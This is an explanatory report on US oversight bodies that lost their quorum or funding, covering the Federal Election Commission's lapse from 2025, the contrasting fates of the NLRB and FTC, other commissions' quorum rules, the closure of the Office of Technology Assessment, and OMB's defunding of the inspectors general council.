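|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2008 | 6 months | 2 | Temporary appointments expired |
| September 2019 to June 2020 | 9 months | 3 | A resignation, with two seats already empty since resignations in 2017 and 2018 |
| July to December 2020 | Nearly 6 months | 3 | A resignation |
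| From 1 May 2025 | 19 months by December 2026 | 3, then 2 | Two resignations and a dismissal |

The commission lost its quorum in 2008 because several members held recess appointments, which a president can make while the Senate is away. These appointments expire on a fixed date, and members cannot stay on until they are replaced. In the later cases, the members who left could have stayed, except for the one whom the president dismissed.

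The quorum that returned in June 2020 lasted four weeks. James "Trey" Trainor, a Republican, took his seat on 5 June, which gave the commission the four members it needed, but another Republican resigned on 3 July. Trainor's confirmation had taken 976 days, according to NOTUS, a news site that covers Washington, compared with 12 days for the quickest one it mentions.

### How the 2025 loss came about

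The commission began 2025 with six members. Sean Cooksey, a Republican, resigned on 20 January to become counsel to Vice President Vance. President Trump then dismissed Weintraub, the chair, effective 31 January; she and several senators called the dismissal illegal. With four members left, every decision had to be unanimous. Allen Dickerson, another Republican, resigned on 30 April, the last day of his term, although the holdover rule would have let him stay. Trainor left in October to run for Congress.

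All three commissioners who resigned were Republicans. Had the president not dismissed Weintraub, the commission would have kept four members until October 2025, when Trainor's departure would have ended its quorum anyway. The dismissal therefore brought the halt forward by five months. The lack of replacements better explains the next fourteen months without a quorum.

For more than nine months the president nominated nobody. NOTUS reported during that time that he had already had the names of three candidates for months, so a slow search does not explain the delay. In February 2026 he nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. Democratic senators objected in a letter published by the Office of Senator Padilla (2026). The Senate had for years confirmed commissioners in pairs, one from each side, and the Senate Democratic leader had sent the White House a Democratic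 candidate months earlier.

The Republican-controlled Senate then took another nine months to hold a hearing. A person familiar with the committee's work blamed unfinished paperwork. The president had also told Republican lawmakers in March that the Senate should approve nothing until it passed his voter ID bill, as NOTUS's *The FEC’s Investigation Backlog is Growing* reports.

The situation changed on 3 November, when Democrats won control of the Senate from January in the midterm election. Ten former Republican commissioners promptly urged the Senate's majority leader to confirm the two nominees, warning that Democrats could otherwise block them "indefinitely". The signatories included Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, according to *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026). The committee held its hearing in mid-November and advanced both nominees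 on 1 December in a party-line vote.

The full Senate was due to vote on a list of more than 100 nominees on the evening of 7 December. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, thought confirmation was likely. Issue One described the quorum as restored in a press release that day, *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, but issued it before the vote, so it is not evidence of the result.

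Confirmation would give the commission two Republicans and two Democrats. Any one of the four could then block any decision by voting against it, and the next departure would halt the commission again.

### What stopped and what went on

Without a quorum, the commission could not resolve enforcement and audit matters, implement rules, issue advisory opinions or litigate most cases, according to a statement its Democratic chair, Shana Broussard, made after a year without one (Broussard, 2026, *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary*). Staff lawyers still accepted complaints and recommended whether to pursue them, but the commission could not vote on their recommendations.

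The commission also lost the power to issue advisory opinions, a less obvious loss than fines. A campaign planning something new can ask the commission whether it is legal, and is safe from penalties if it follows the answer in good faith. The commission issued eight such opinions in fiscal 2025, usually within about six weeks of a complete request. Without a quorum, a cautious candidate has to rely on a private lawyer's guess about what is legal.

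The commission prepared for some of this in December 2007, when it was about to fall to two members. It added a section to Directive 10, its internal rules of procedure, for periods with fewer than four commissioners. The remaining members can still meet, approve public guides, appoint certain staff and handle basic administration, if all of them attend. During the 2019 lapse, the FEC (2019) gave other examples, such as notices of filing dates, plans for settling campaign debts and appeals over requests for records. Directive 10 cannot go much further because the statute requires four votes for the main powers, and the commission cannot waive that requirement.

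In 2008 the two remaining commissioners tried to stretch these limits by discussing requests for advisory opinions in public without voting on them. Some lawyers argued that they had no authority to do even that. Donald McGahn, who represented a senator's campaign committee and was confirmed by the Senate as a commissioner a few months later, withdrew his client's request.

Directive 10 also blocks any motion whose supporting votes all come from one party, a safeguard that nobody had needed before October 2025. Trainor's departure left two Democrats, who therefore cannot approve even the administrative business that the directive was meant to keep going. They could not formally adopt the commission's own budget request in April 2026, so the finance office wrote a "draft" and sent it to Congress at their direction. The safeguard stops one party from running the commission alone, but when one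 party's members all leave, the commission loses most of what the 2007 rules had preserved.

Disclosure continued because it depends on staff and existing law, not on new votes. Campaigns must still file reports. The public can see electronic filings within minutes, and staff check the reports and write to campaigns about excessive contributions or missing information. In fiscal 2025, staff processed 88% of reports within 30 days, above the target of 65%. Campaigns and committees reported 503 million transactions for the 2024 election cycle, up from 45 million for 2012. Training and telephone help also continued, and the Justice Department can prosecute campaign finance crimes without the commission.

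Public Citizen's statement that the commission "closed its doors" in October 2025 is misleading. The closure notice that Public Citizen quotes says even the review of reports would stop, which fits that autumn's lapse in federal funding better than the loss of a quorum.

### The backlog, the fines and the staff

Broussard counted 190 pending enforcement matters in December 2025 and 195 in March 2026. According to CBS News figures that Greenwood repeats, there were 307 by October 2026, about twice the 154 of a year earlier. Nearly three-quarters of that year's increase came after early March, as the midterm campaigns got going.

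Public Citizen calls the 307 pending cases a record, but the totals in 2020 appear to have been higher. Doyle's *Back-in-Business Federal Election Commission Faces Case Backlog* gives Weintraub's count of 350 complaints in May of that year, and Connecticut Public reported about 446 that December, though the counts may not cover quite the same things. The age of the present cases is more worrying than their number. The commission has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty, and about a third of the pending cases are near that limit. Many of these penalties will probably never be collected, whatever the Senate does.

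The commission closed 154 cases in fiscal 2025, or 22 for each month it had a quorum. At that rate, a restored commission would need about 14 months to clear the remaining 307 cases, if no new complaints arrived and it had as many staff as before.

The commission issued no fines in fiscal 2026. In April, NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* put the year's total so far at zero, and the commission still had no quorum when the fiscal year ended in September. The lack of a quorum explains why there were no fines that year, but not the whole decline, because penalties had fallen every year since fiscal 2022, when they totalled about $3.6 million.

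The commission also lost staff, and had 250 employees on 1 January 2026, the fewest since fiscal 1990. Their number had fallen by nearly 11% over the ten years to 2024, and then by another 17% in fifteen months. The commission lacked a quorum for just over half of those fifteen months, but jobs were also being cut across the federal government, so it is hard to say how many people left because of the lapse. A new quorum would not bring back the people who left, and the commission's latest financial report estimates that departures in fiscal 2026 alone took away 229 years of institutional knowledge.

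Congress has kept funding the commission, but at $80.857 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, which is a cut after inflation. For 2027 the White House budget office proposed $73.9 million, while the commission's draft request is for $87.8 million, largely for staff and for replacing computer systems that are in many cases 20 to 30 years old. The electronic filing system suffered outages days before the 2026 midterms, after a suspected hack. A quorum alone would not have fixed the commission's weak security controls, which auditors had warned about in June 2025 and partly blamed on old systems and years of tight budgets.

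Low pay may make future quorum lapses more likely. A long pay freeze has kept commissioners' salaries at $158,500, less than many of their staff earn. In December 2024, while it could still vote, the commission asked Congress to raise the salaries, arguing that higher pay might make it easier to find suitable nominees. Congress has not done so.

### Suing the alleged offender directly

Campaign finance law gives complainants a fallback. Tom Moore, a former FEC staff member, told NOTUS that it "exists precisely for moments like this one." If the commission dismisses a complaint, or fails to act on it within 120 days, the person who filed it can ask a federal court in Washington to declare the dismissal or inaction unlawful. If the court agrees, it can give the commission 30 days to comply. If the commission does not, the complainant can sue the alleged offender directly.

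A commission without a quorum can hardly contest a suit over its delays. Senate Majority PAC, a large Democratic fundraising group, filed such a suit in 2026. In its two-page *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), the FEC told the judge that defending the case would take four votes, which it did not have, and that it would inform the target of the original complaint. A court must still find that the delay was unlawful, but the commission cannot argue otherwise, and it cannot act within 30 days if it loses.

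Private suits, the fallback, have so far filled only a small part of the gap, and some 300 matters are still waiting. The process is slow enough that Giffords, a gun control group that complained to the commission about the National Rifle Association in 2018, was not able to sue it until November 2021. Complainants must also pay their own lawyers and show that the violation harmed them, which rules out many ordinary citizens. They have no power to investigate before they sue, and a suit cannot produce an advisory opinion, a new rule or an audit. Several former commissioners and lawyers expect the courts to take on more of the commission's work if the lapses continue.

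### Does the lapse invite violations?

Weintraub says the commission's dysfunction "makes following the law optional" and emboldens the people most inclined to break it. Smith answers that "no decent attorney" would tell a client to go ahead because the commission lacks a quorum. The five-year limit partly supports him, since a campaign that broke the law in 2026 could still face a penalty in 2031. But campaigns can also see that the same limit is about to protect people in perhaps a hundred older cases.

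Nobody has measured whether violations rose. The backlog is a poor guide because it grows when cases stop closing, even if complaints arrive at the usual rate. Civil penalties were also a weak deterrent before the lapse. They came to about $1 million in fiscal 2025, while campaigns and committees raised $28 billion for the 2024 elections. Smith is probably right about well-advised campaigns, which have reputations to protect and could still face prosecution for deliberate crimes. Weintraub's warning is about people who would risk a violation if they expected no one to act in time, and a delay of several years plausibly matters to them.

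Other former chairs disagree about whether much of value has been lost. Lee Goodman, a Republican, told NOTUS that "life goes on" without the commission and that this raises the question of whether democracy needs it. Cooksey rejects the idea that more regulation of political speech is good, though he signed the letter asking for a quorum. Trevor Potter, also a Republican and now head of the Campaign Legal Center, wants a strong watchdog that holds politicians and their backers to account.

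## Why did the US labour board stop when the Federal Trade Commission carried on?

In January 2025 President Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox, a Democrat, from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which oversees union elections and decides complaints that private employers or unions have broken labour law. In March he removed both Democrats from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Each agency then had only two of its five seats filled. The NLRB decided almost nothing for the next eleven months, while the FTC kept suing companies and settling with them. Their quorum rules explain much of the difference, but not all of it.

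### Two agencies with two members each

The labour board's statute sets a fixed quorum of three and does not let members stay on after their terms expire. The trade commission's statute sets no quorum, so the commissioners have written their own rule. The FTC's *Quorums* (2005) changed the quorum from "a majority of the members of the Commission" to a majority of those who are in office and have not recused themselves from the matter. If the old wording meant a majority of the five seats, it would have halted the commission in March 2025, when only two members remained. Under the new wording, those two could form a quorum.

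In *Can Two FTC Commissioners of the Same Party Constitute a Quorum?*, the law firm Kelley Drye recalled that the commission authorised a lawsuit by two votes to none in 2017. Two Democrats voted for it and the only Republican recused herself, so Democrats could hardly object when two Republicans did the same. The two Republicans had to agree, because a split vote would have blocked any action. A third Republican, Mark Meador, joined them in April 2025, and that September the commission obtained a $2.5 billion settlement from Amazon over its Prime subscriptions. In November 2026 the president nominated Christopher Mufarrige, a director at the agency, as another commissioner, as Appel (2026) reported in *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner*.

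### Eleven months without a working board

The labour board could operate with two vacancies but not three, and it already had two because the Senate had failed to confirm nominees for both seats in late 2024 (MacDonald, *NLRB Regains a Quorum, but Few Quick Changes Expected*). Wilcox's dismissal therefore halted the board at once. Courts briefly reinstated her in March 2025 and again in April, but she lost on appeal. *Tracking National Labor Relations Board actions through its administrative data* (Howard, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the board published three decisions in March and none in February or from April through July. That made five months without a published decision, compared with four such months in the 89 years before 2025.

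Marvin Kaplan, a Republican, left when his term expired in August, leaving only David Prouty, a Democrat. The president took six months to nominate anyone for the vacant seats, and the Senate took another five to confirm James Murphy and Scott Mayer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Plucks ‘Low-Hanging Fruit’ Since Quorum Restored* (2026). The Senate confirmed them on 18 December 2025, and they took office on 7 January 2026. As at the Federal Election Commission, slow appointments account for most of the lapse.

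Much of the agency's work never reaches the board. A worker who thinks her employer fired her for organising a union files a charge with a regional office. Staff there investigate, and if they find merit in the charge but can't settle it, the regional director issues a complaint. An administrative law judge within the agency then hears the evidence and decides the case, and the losing side can appeal to the board. Multhaup, a lawyer for unions, explains in *A Labor Agency with No Labor Board* that most meritorious charges end in a settlement. In almost four years of practice, only one of hers had led to a board decision.

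The regional offices kept working through the lapse. Howard and colleagues report that by 21 August 2025 the offices had closed about 11,800 unfair labour practice cases, at least 1,600 more than the agency had closed by the same date in 2023 or 2024. They had also closed about 1,700 election cases, about 400 fewer than a year earlier but more than in any other year since 2017. Regional directors continued to certify unions that won elections.

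The board had standing rules for periods without a quorum. They require normal operations to continue "to the greatest extent permitted by law", and they send some motions, such as requests for a default judgment, to the chief administrative law judge, according to the law firm Littler. One of the rules sped up some elections. Normally an employer can have the ballots impounded by asking the board to review a regional director's decision to hold a vote, but when the board has no quorum, officials count the ballots without waiting.

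Cases got stuck on appeal. A judge might order an employer to rehire a worker with back pay, but once the employer appealed, nobody could enforce the order until the board ruled. Lauren McFerran, a former chair of the board, told NOTUS that anyone who wanted to stall a case could. Losing governments do much the same when they appeal to the WTO's empty Appellate Body, though the delay at the labour board lasted months instead of years. Even workers whose employers had not appealed could have to wait. Of the first 28 rulings after the quorum returned, 15 adopted judges' orders that neither side had challenged.

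Employers could also use the lapse to delay bargaining with a new union. Workers at a Whole Foods store in Philadelphia voted 130 to 100 for a union, and the company sued to overturn the result, arguing that a regional director could not certify it while the board lacked a quorum.

New York and California passed laws that would have let their own labour boards take on private-sector cases. New York's law applied when the federal board could not act. Morgan Lewis' *The Board Is Back* (2025) reports that the NLRB sued to block both laws, arguing that federal law leaves no room for them. At the time, the NLRB could not decide appeals itself.

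### What came back with the quorum

Murphy told Congress that 500 cases were waiting for the board in October 2025. The backlog had reached 591 before the new members began to cut it, and had fallen to 381 by early June 2026, according to the NLRB's *ICYMI* (2026). The new members started with the easy cases. Bloomberg Law counted 78 decisions in the first six weeks, of which only seven contained legal analysis that binds future cases, and that analysis was never longer than three pages.

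The lapse does not explain all of the agency's delays. Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Has 17,000 Open Unfair Labor Cases, Operations Chief Says* (2026) reported in March that almost 10,000 of the regional offices' open investigations were more than six months old. Those offices kept their power to investigate throughout the lapse, but they had lost staff. More than 150 employees, including four administrative law judges, left the agency in a year and eight joined, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Staff Exodus Hinders Board From Digging Out of Backlog* (2026). Some cases were already old when the lapse began. In early 2026 the board upheld a union's victory in a January 2023 vote at a Trader Joe's shop. Both sides had finished their written arguments in February 2024, almost a year before the board lost its quorum.

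With two Republicans and one Democrat, the board could hear cases from January 2026 but was unlikely to reverse the pro-union decisions of the Biden years, because by custom it overrules precedents only when three members vote to do so. Regulations need only a simple majority, so Murphy and Mayer were able to revive a rule from Trump's first term that makes it harder to hold companies responsible for the employees of their contractors and franchisees.

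The restored quorum was due to lapse in August 2026, when Prouty's term ended. On 7 August the Senate confirmed Prouty for a second term, along with James Macy, a Republican, in a 51–47 vote on a block of more than 70 nominees. Wiessner (2026), in *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*, noted that this gave Republicans the third vote they needed. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that in September they used it to overturn a precedent that had protected workers who lost their temper on picket lines.

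The lack of a quorum had preserved that precedent for eleven months, and the three-vote custom then preserved it until Macy arrived. A board without a quorum can't repeal its predecessors' policies, though it can't enforce them very well either. The board's 2023 election rules, which help unions get to a vote sooner, stayed in force throughout 2025 for the same reason. A president who wants to change a commission's decisions therefore has some reason to fill its seats, but one who only wants it to do less can leave them empty.

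### The attempt to work with two members

The labour board had faced a similar shortage of members in 2007 and tried to get around it by delegating its powers. Under its statute, the full board's quorum is three "at all times". But the board can delegate any of its powers to a group of three or more members, and the group's quorum is two.

In December 2007 the board had four members, and two of their terms would expire at the end of the year. On 20 December the four delegated all of the board's powers to a group of three members, Wilma Liebman, Peter Schaumber and Peter Kirsanow, with effect from 28 December. Kirsanow's term was one of the two expiring, and he left on 31 December. Liebman and Schaumber then acted as a two-member quorum of the three-member group, a method the Justice Department's legal advisers had approved in 2003. Over the next 27 months they decided almost 600 cases, including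 two against New Process Steel, which argued that the two members had no authority to decide cases.

In *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court agreed with the company by five votes to four. Justice Stevens accepted that the government's reading fitted the text "in a narrow sense". But on that reading, the group needed three members only when the board delegated its powers to it. The board could include someone for one minute before her term expired and then let the other two run the agency indefinitely, which would make the three-member quorum meaningless. Stevens concluded that the delegation stayed valid only while the group had three members. The two-member group quorum still had a use, because two members could decide a case if the third was disqualified from it.

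He had two further reasons. When Congress enlarged the board from three seats to five in 1947, it also raised the quorum from two to three, and it could have left the old number in place if it wanted two members to suffice. The board's own practice pointed the same way. It had usually formed a new group when a member's term ended, and when it fell to two members in 1993–94 and again in 2001–02, it issued no decisions. (Those two gaps account for three of the four silent months that Howard and colleagues found before 2025.)

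Justice Kennedy's dissent relied on a clause under which a vacancy does not impair the remaining members' right to exercise the board's powers. He argued that Liebman and Schaumber were exercising those powers as remaining members. He conceded that Congress had probably not expected two people to run the board for years, but thought it even clearer that Congress had not intended the board to shut down. Stevens answered that Congress could easily authorise a two-member board if it wanted one. Congress has not done so since. The majority's reading better explains why the statute specifies three members, but the events of 2025 are close to the shutdown Kennedy feared.

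The ruling put almost 600 decisions in doubt. The parties in many of those cases had presumably already settled or complied, but anyone still contesting an order in court now had a complete defence.

### Delegations that survived

The Court limited its holding to groups of board members. Stevens wrote in a footnote that the holding cast no doubt on earlier delegations to the board's general counsel or regional directors, but the Court did not decide whether those delegations were valid.

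In 2014 the Supreme Court found that three recess appointments to the board had been invalid, so the board had unknowingly lacked a quorum until August 2013, while its regional directors kept running elections. In *UC Health v. NLRB*, the D.C. Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court in Washington, held by two votes to one that a regional director could still conduct an election and certify its result without a board quorum. It reached the same conclusion in a second case that year. Both elections took place under agreements that let either side ask the board for review, as the D.C. Circuit (2018) later explained, so the directors' decisions were not necessarily final.

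In those cases the judges deferred to the board's interpretation of its statute because they found it reasonable. In 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies in this way. During the 2025 lapse, employers including SeaWorld's Discovery Cove and the outdoor retailer REI argued that regional directors could not act without a board. The restored board rejected the argument in its first decision, *Satellite Healthcare*, on 15 January 2026, noting that the 2024 ruling had expressly left earlier judgments standing. The law firm Frantz Ward, in *What Can Employers Expect From the New NLRB Quorum?* (2026), adds that the labour statute expressly authorises delegation to regional directors for elections. Satellite could still appeal to a federal court. If it won, the next lapse would stop elections as well as board decisions.

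So a delegation to the remaining members failed, while delegations to staff have survived so far. Much depends on the statute's wording. The National Mediation Board's delegation to a single member survived in court, but that board's statute lets it assign work to an individual member, while the NLRB's statute requires a group of three.

### Who writes the quorum rule

When a statute sets no quorum, the common-law rule is that a majority of the whole body must be present, and a majority of those present can act. The Supreme Court (1967) allowed the FTC to follow that rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, went further and adopted a rule that lets its quorum fall when seats are vacant.

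In March 1995 the SEC had three of its five members and thought it might lose another. Its *Establishment of Commission Quorum Requirement* (1995) set the quorum at three members. If fewer than three are in office, the quorum is the number in office, even if that is one. If recusals leave two members available for a case, those two are enough, but the commission did not extend this to cases where recusals leave only one.

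In December 1995, with two commissioners in office, the SEC upheld penalties against Falcon Trading Group, a brokerage firm accused of refusing to honour two large share purchases. Falcon challenged the SEC's quorum rule, arguing that two members out of five could not decide its case. In *Falcon Trading Group, Ltd. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1996), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency with broad power to make rules may set its own quorum unless Congress has set one. The court read the 1967 judgment as permitting, but not requiring, agencies to use the common-law rule.

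The labour board can't copy the SEC because Congress fixed its quorum in the statute. The same is true of several other commissions, with varied results:

| Body | Quorum | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour board (NLRB) | Three, by statute | Fell to two members in January 2025 and one in August | Almost no board decisions for eleven months; regional offices kept working |
| Federal Trade Commission | Majority of members in office, by its own rule | Fell to two in March 2025 | Kept deciding |
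| Securities and Exchange Commission | Three, or all members if fewer are in office, by its own rule | Fell to two in 1995 | Kept deciding, and won in court |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Three, or two after vacancies, with a time limit, by statute | Fell to two in July 2006 | Worked for six months, then halted |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Three, by statute | Fell to two in February 2017 | No major pipeline approvals for six months; staff handled routine filings |
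| Merit Systems Protection Board | Two of three | Fell to one in January 2017 and none in March 2019 | No decisions on appeals for five years |

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's statute compromises by lowering the quorum when seats are vacant. The quorum is normally three, but it falls to two if vacancies leave only three members. If they leave only two, those two can act together for six months. This is meant to give the president and the Senate time to find a replacement without letting two people run the commission permanently. In 2006 they didn't find one in time, and in January 2007 the commission lost its power to issue rules and order recalls. Congress passed a law that August to let two members act for another six months, and had to step in again in 2008. In 2025 three dismissals and a resignation left the commission with one member, which the statute doesn't provide for.

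The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines and regulates wholesale electricity prices, had some warning that it would lose its quorum. Two seats were already empty in January 2017 when President Trump replaced its chair, Norman Bay, who then announced that he would resign in early February. Before he left, the commissioners approved several large pipelines and delegated a limited set of powers to staff. The delegation mattered most for prices, because a utility's proposed new rates generally take effect after 60 days if the commission does nothing. Staff could now suspend the rates for a time and make them subject to refund, so a future quorum could still rule on them. Applications for major new pipelines, which staff had no power to approve, waited until two new members took office in August.

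The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, shows how little a lone member can do under a fixed quorum. After its chair left in January 2017, Mark Robbins was the only member. He kept reading appeals and recording votes for two years, but his votes could not count without a second member's, and he left in February 2019 before one arrived. The board then had no members for three years. If neither side asked the board to review a judge's decision, the decision became final without the formal signature that orders from the labour board's judges required, so those employees did not have to wait for one.

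### What else separated the two agencies

The FTC and the labour board are close to a natural experiment because each had two members left, but they differed in more than their quorum rules. Both trade commissioners were Republicans, while the labour board had one member from each party. Under a sitting-member quorum, Prouty and Kaplan could have decided only the cases on which they agreed. That might still have been many, since Liebman and Schaumber, who also came from different parties, decided about 22 cases a month. At that pace, Prouty and Kaplan could have decided about 150 cases between February and August 2025.

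The president also seems to have felt less urgency about filling the labour board. He nominated Meador to the FTC in January 2025, before the dismissals there, but nominated nobody to the labour board until July. Even with a fixed quorum of three, the FTC would have stopped for only about a month that spring, although it would have stopped again in November, when one of its three members left. The agencies therefore fared differently partly because the president and the Senate filled seats faster at the FTC.

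The quorum rule may have affected that speed too. If the labour board's quorum had been a majority of sitting members, Prouty would have held all of its powers alone from late August 2025. Rather than leave a Democrat in that position for four months, a Republican president would probably have dismissed him or pressed the Senate to confirm the nominees sooner. With a fixed quorum, the president could wait without leaving the board's powers to a Democrat.

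The drawback of basing a quorum on sitting members is that a few like-minded members can end up running a commission. In June 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, began eight rulemakings with a single commissioner. The SEC had three members that summer, all Republicans, and expected to lose one in November. *Low Tide at the SEC* (Supple and Kernisky, 2026) notes that a two-member SEC could still make rules and bring cases without anyone from the minority party, though it could not act if the two members disagreed or either was recused. The White House said it had asked Senate Democrats for names and received none. On 12 November it sent nominees for two SEC seats to the Senate (EconoTimes, *White House Sends Four Nominees for CFTC and SEC Seats to Senate*, 2026). The quorum rule allowed the SEC to keep operating in the meantime, but it would also allow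 a commission to keep operating if the president had no intention of nominating anyone from the other party.

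## What happens when an oversight body's money is withheld?

The Federal Trade Commission could keep operating with two members in 2025 partly because it still had the money to pay its lawyers. A quorum rule doesn't help a body that can't pay its staff. A government can withhold money in four ways. The legislature can approve no funding, or hold the budget flat while the work grows. The executive can refuse to release money the legislature has approved. And if a body has to request its funds, its own head can decline to ask.

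American courts can do nothing about the first two, because money can leave the Treasury only under a law and no court can order Congress to pass one. The other two can end up in court because Congress has already provided the money.

### Congress's technical advisers

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology, closed in 1995 because Congress stopped funding it. It is the closest precedent for most AI safety institutes because, like them, it employed technical experts and had no power to issue orders.

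Congress created the office in 1972 because its members had few technical experts of their own. The executive branch usually proposed new technologies and supplied the experts who testified about them. Representative Chuck Mosher complained in the House debate that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

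A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set the office's policies and chose its director. Committee chairs, the board and the director could all request studies. From fiscal 1985 Congress capped the staff at 143, and the office also relied heavily on contractors. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal 1995.

In just over two decades the office produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to workshop proceedings, on subjects such as energy, health care and national security. It set out Congress's options and their likely effects but did not recommend which to choose. Unlike AI safety institutes, which run their own tests, the office had to rely on other people's research because the statute barred it from running laboratories or test facilities.

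One of its most disputed reports was a 1984 paper on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The physicist Ashton Carter, who wrote it, concluded that a near-perfect shield was too remote a prospect to base policy on. Experts from the missile defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. The office's director had three analysts review it, and they told him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, considered the reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence and accused part of the office of putting "the political goal of discrediting SDI" ahead of balanced analysis. In the same critique, Heritage praised the office's independence and quality controls.

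### The decision to fund nothing

Republicans took control of both chambers of Congress in January 1995 after promising to shrink the government. The House did not formally appoint its members to the board of the Office of Technology Assessment that year, so the senators served alone. Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* that negotiators from the two chambers agreed on 27 July to close the office. Congress provided $3.6 million for an orderly closure, and the office shut at the end of September.

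The main argument for closing the office was duplication. Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, said that the Congressional Research Service and Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could do the same studies. He conceded that the office had "done a good job".

Other critics said the reports came too late. A full assessment could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, recalled that many arrived well after Congress had decided. The third complaint was political bias. Newt Gingrich, Speaker of the House in 1995, still held that view when he wrote to E&E News for its article *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*. He called the office a "staff driven bureaucracy" made up largely of liberal Democrats, and said members could get advice directly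 from scientists.

Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants, that the research service was busy with members' requests, and that both were likely to face cuts or extra work. Some Republicans also wanted to save the office. Henry Hyde backed a plan to cut its budget by about a third, to $15 million, and move it into the research service. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that such a merger would substantially harm the research service, and the merger did not happen.

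GAO's later record undermines the duplication argument. GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002 and had produced 16 by the end of 2019, or fewer than one a year. OTA had published more than 30 items a year. Many of those were short papers, so the comparison overstates OTA's lead, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

The complaint about slow reports is better supported, since participants in a 2018 workshop on improving Congress's scientific advice also made it. Bias is harder to judge. Democrats chaired every House committee from the office's founding until 1995, so even scrupulous staff would have spent much of their time on questions that Democrats asked. The board's seats were split evenly between the parties, but this did not persuade Republicans that the work was neutral.

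### A law without a budget

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, which still provides for a director, a board, an advisory council and the right to obtain information from federal agencies. To revive the office, Congress would only have to fund it and fill the board and council seats.

Supporters have been trying to do this for a quarter of a century:

- In 2001 Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, introduced a bill that was mostly the 1972 act with a new title and some money added, according to Physics Today's *Legislation to Revive OTA Focuses on Science Advice to Congress*.
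- For fiscal 2011 he asked for $2.5 million to restart the office, with the idea that its budget would later grow to about $35 million, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment* describes.
- In December 2015 Bill Foster, another physicist in the House, and 14 other members asked the Speaker to restore the funding. Two of them were Republicans, notes Ambrose (2016), in *Another Physicist Congressman Attempts to Revive the Office of Technology Assessment*.
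- In June 2018 the House rejected another attempt to provide $2.5 million, according to i360Gov's *Former Staffers*.
- In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final law provided nothing.

OTA's substitutes have since become an argument against reviving it. Congress asked the National Academy of Public Administration whether Congress needed a separate science adviser. The academy did not evaluate bringing back OTA, because Congress had spent years building up GAO's work in the same area. Only a few members seemed committed to a full revival at a House hearing in December 2019, according to an account published by the Office of Rep. Casten (2019). The committee's senior Republican pointed to GAO's new technology team, and the Democratic chair replied that GAO was "still far from filling the gap".

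The surviving statute has been of little use because the office depends on annual votes and gets nothing unless both chambers agree to fund it. Until 1995 they routinely did. Since then, the office's supporters have had to win a new majority in each chamber in the same year, and they have never done so.

It probably also mattered that nobody outside Congress needed the office's decisions. When the labour board lost its quorum, workers and employers had cases stuck, and some sued. No company lost a licence or a ruling when OTA closed. Scientists, some members of Congress and their staff missed it, but they had no legal claim to its advice. Most AI safety institutes are in a similar position.

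### A flat budget

A legislature can also weaken a body slowly by keeping its budget flat while prices rise. Congress gave the National Labor Relations Board $274.2 million in each of nine consecutive fiscal years, from 2014 to 2022. At 3% inflation, a fixed budget loses about a fifth of its value over that period. By 2022 the board had half as many field staff as in 2002, and that year requests for union elections rose by 53%, to 2,510.

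The board kept working, but its investigations took longer. Its supporters had no single hostile vote to campaign against and nothing to challenge in court. Congress raised the board's budget to $299.2 million for 2023. It has since treated the election commission much as it had treated the board, giving it three identical budgets in a row.

### Money that the president's budget office would not release

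Federal agencies can't spend the money Congress votes them until the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president, releases it in stages, a process called apportionment. This is normally a formality, but in late 2025 OMB closed the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency by withholding its money.

Inspectors general are auditors and investigators who look for fraud and waste inside federal agencies. The council trains staff in their more than 70 offices, investigates complaints against the inspectors themselves and runs a public website with over 30,000 of their reports. It had 34 employees. It had roughly $28 million in a fund with no expiry date, according to Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which opened a lawsuit by three watchdog groups.

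In late September OMB told the council it would release no money for the fiscal year beginning on 1 October. In MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*, an OMB spokesperson justified the decision by saying that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan" and that some had lied to the public. Collins and Grassley (2025), the Republican chairs of the Senate's appropriations and judiciary committees, wrote to OMB that Congress had already provided the money. They saw no reason why the council could not stay open while OMB reviewed its work.

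The council shut on 1 October. It had its own money, so the government shutdown that began the same day was not the cause. Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds* reported that websites for the inspectors general at the Agriculture Department and other agencies went offline. Garcia and Raskin (2025), two senior House Democrats, told OMB that 28 inspectors' offices relied on the council's technical infrastructure. By closing one small support body, OMB partly sidelined dozens of inspectors' offices, because their reports and complaint forms became harder for the public to reach.

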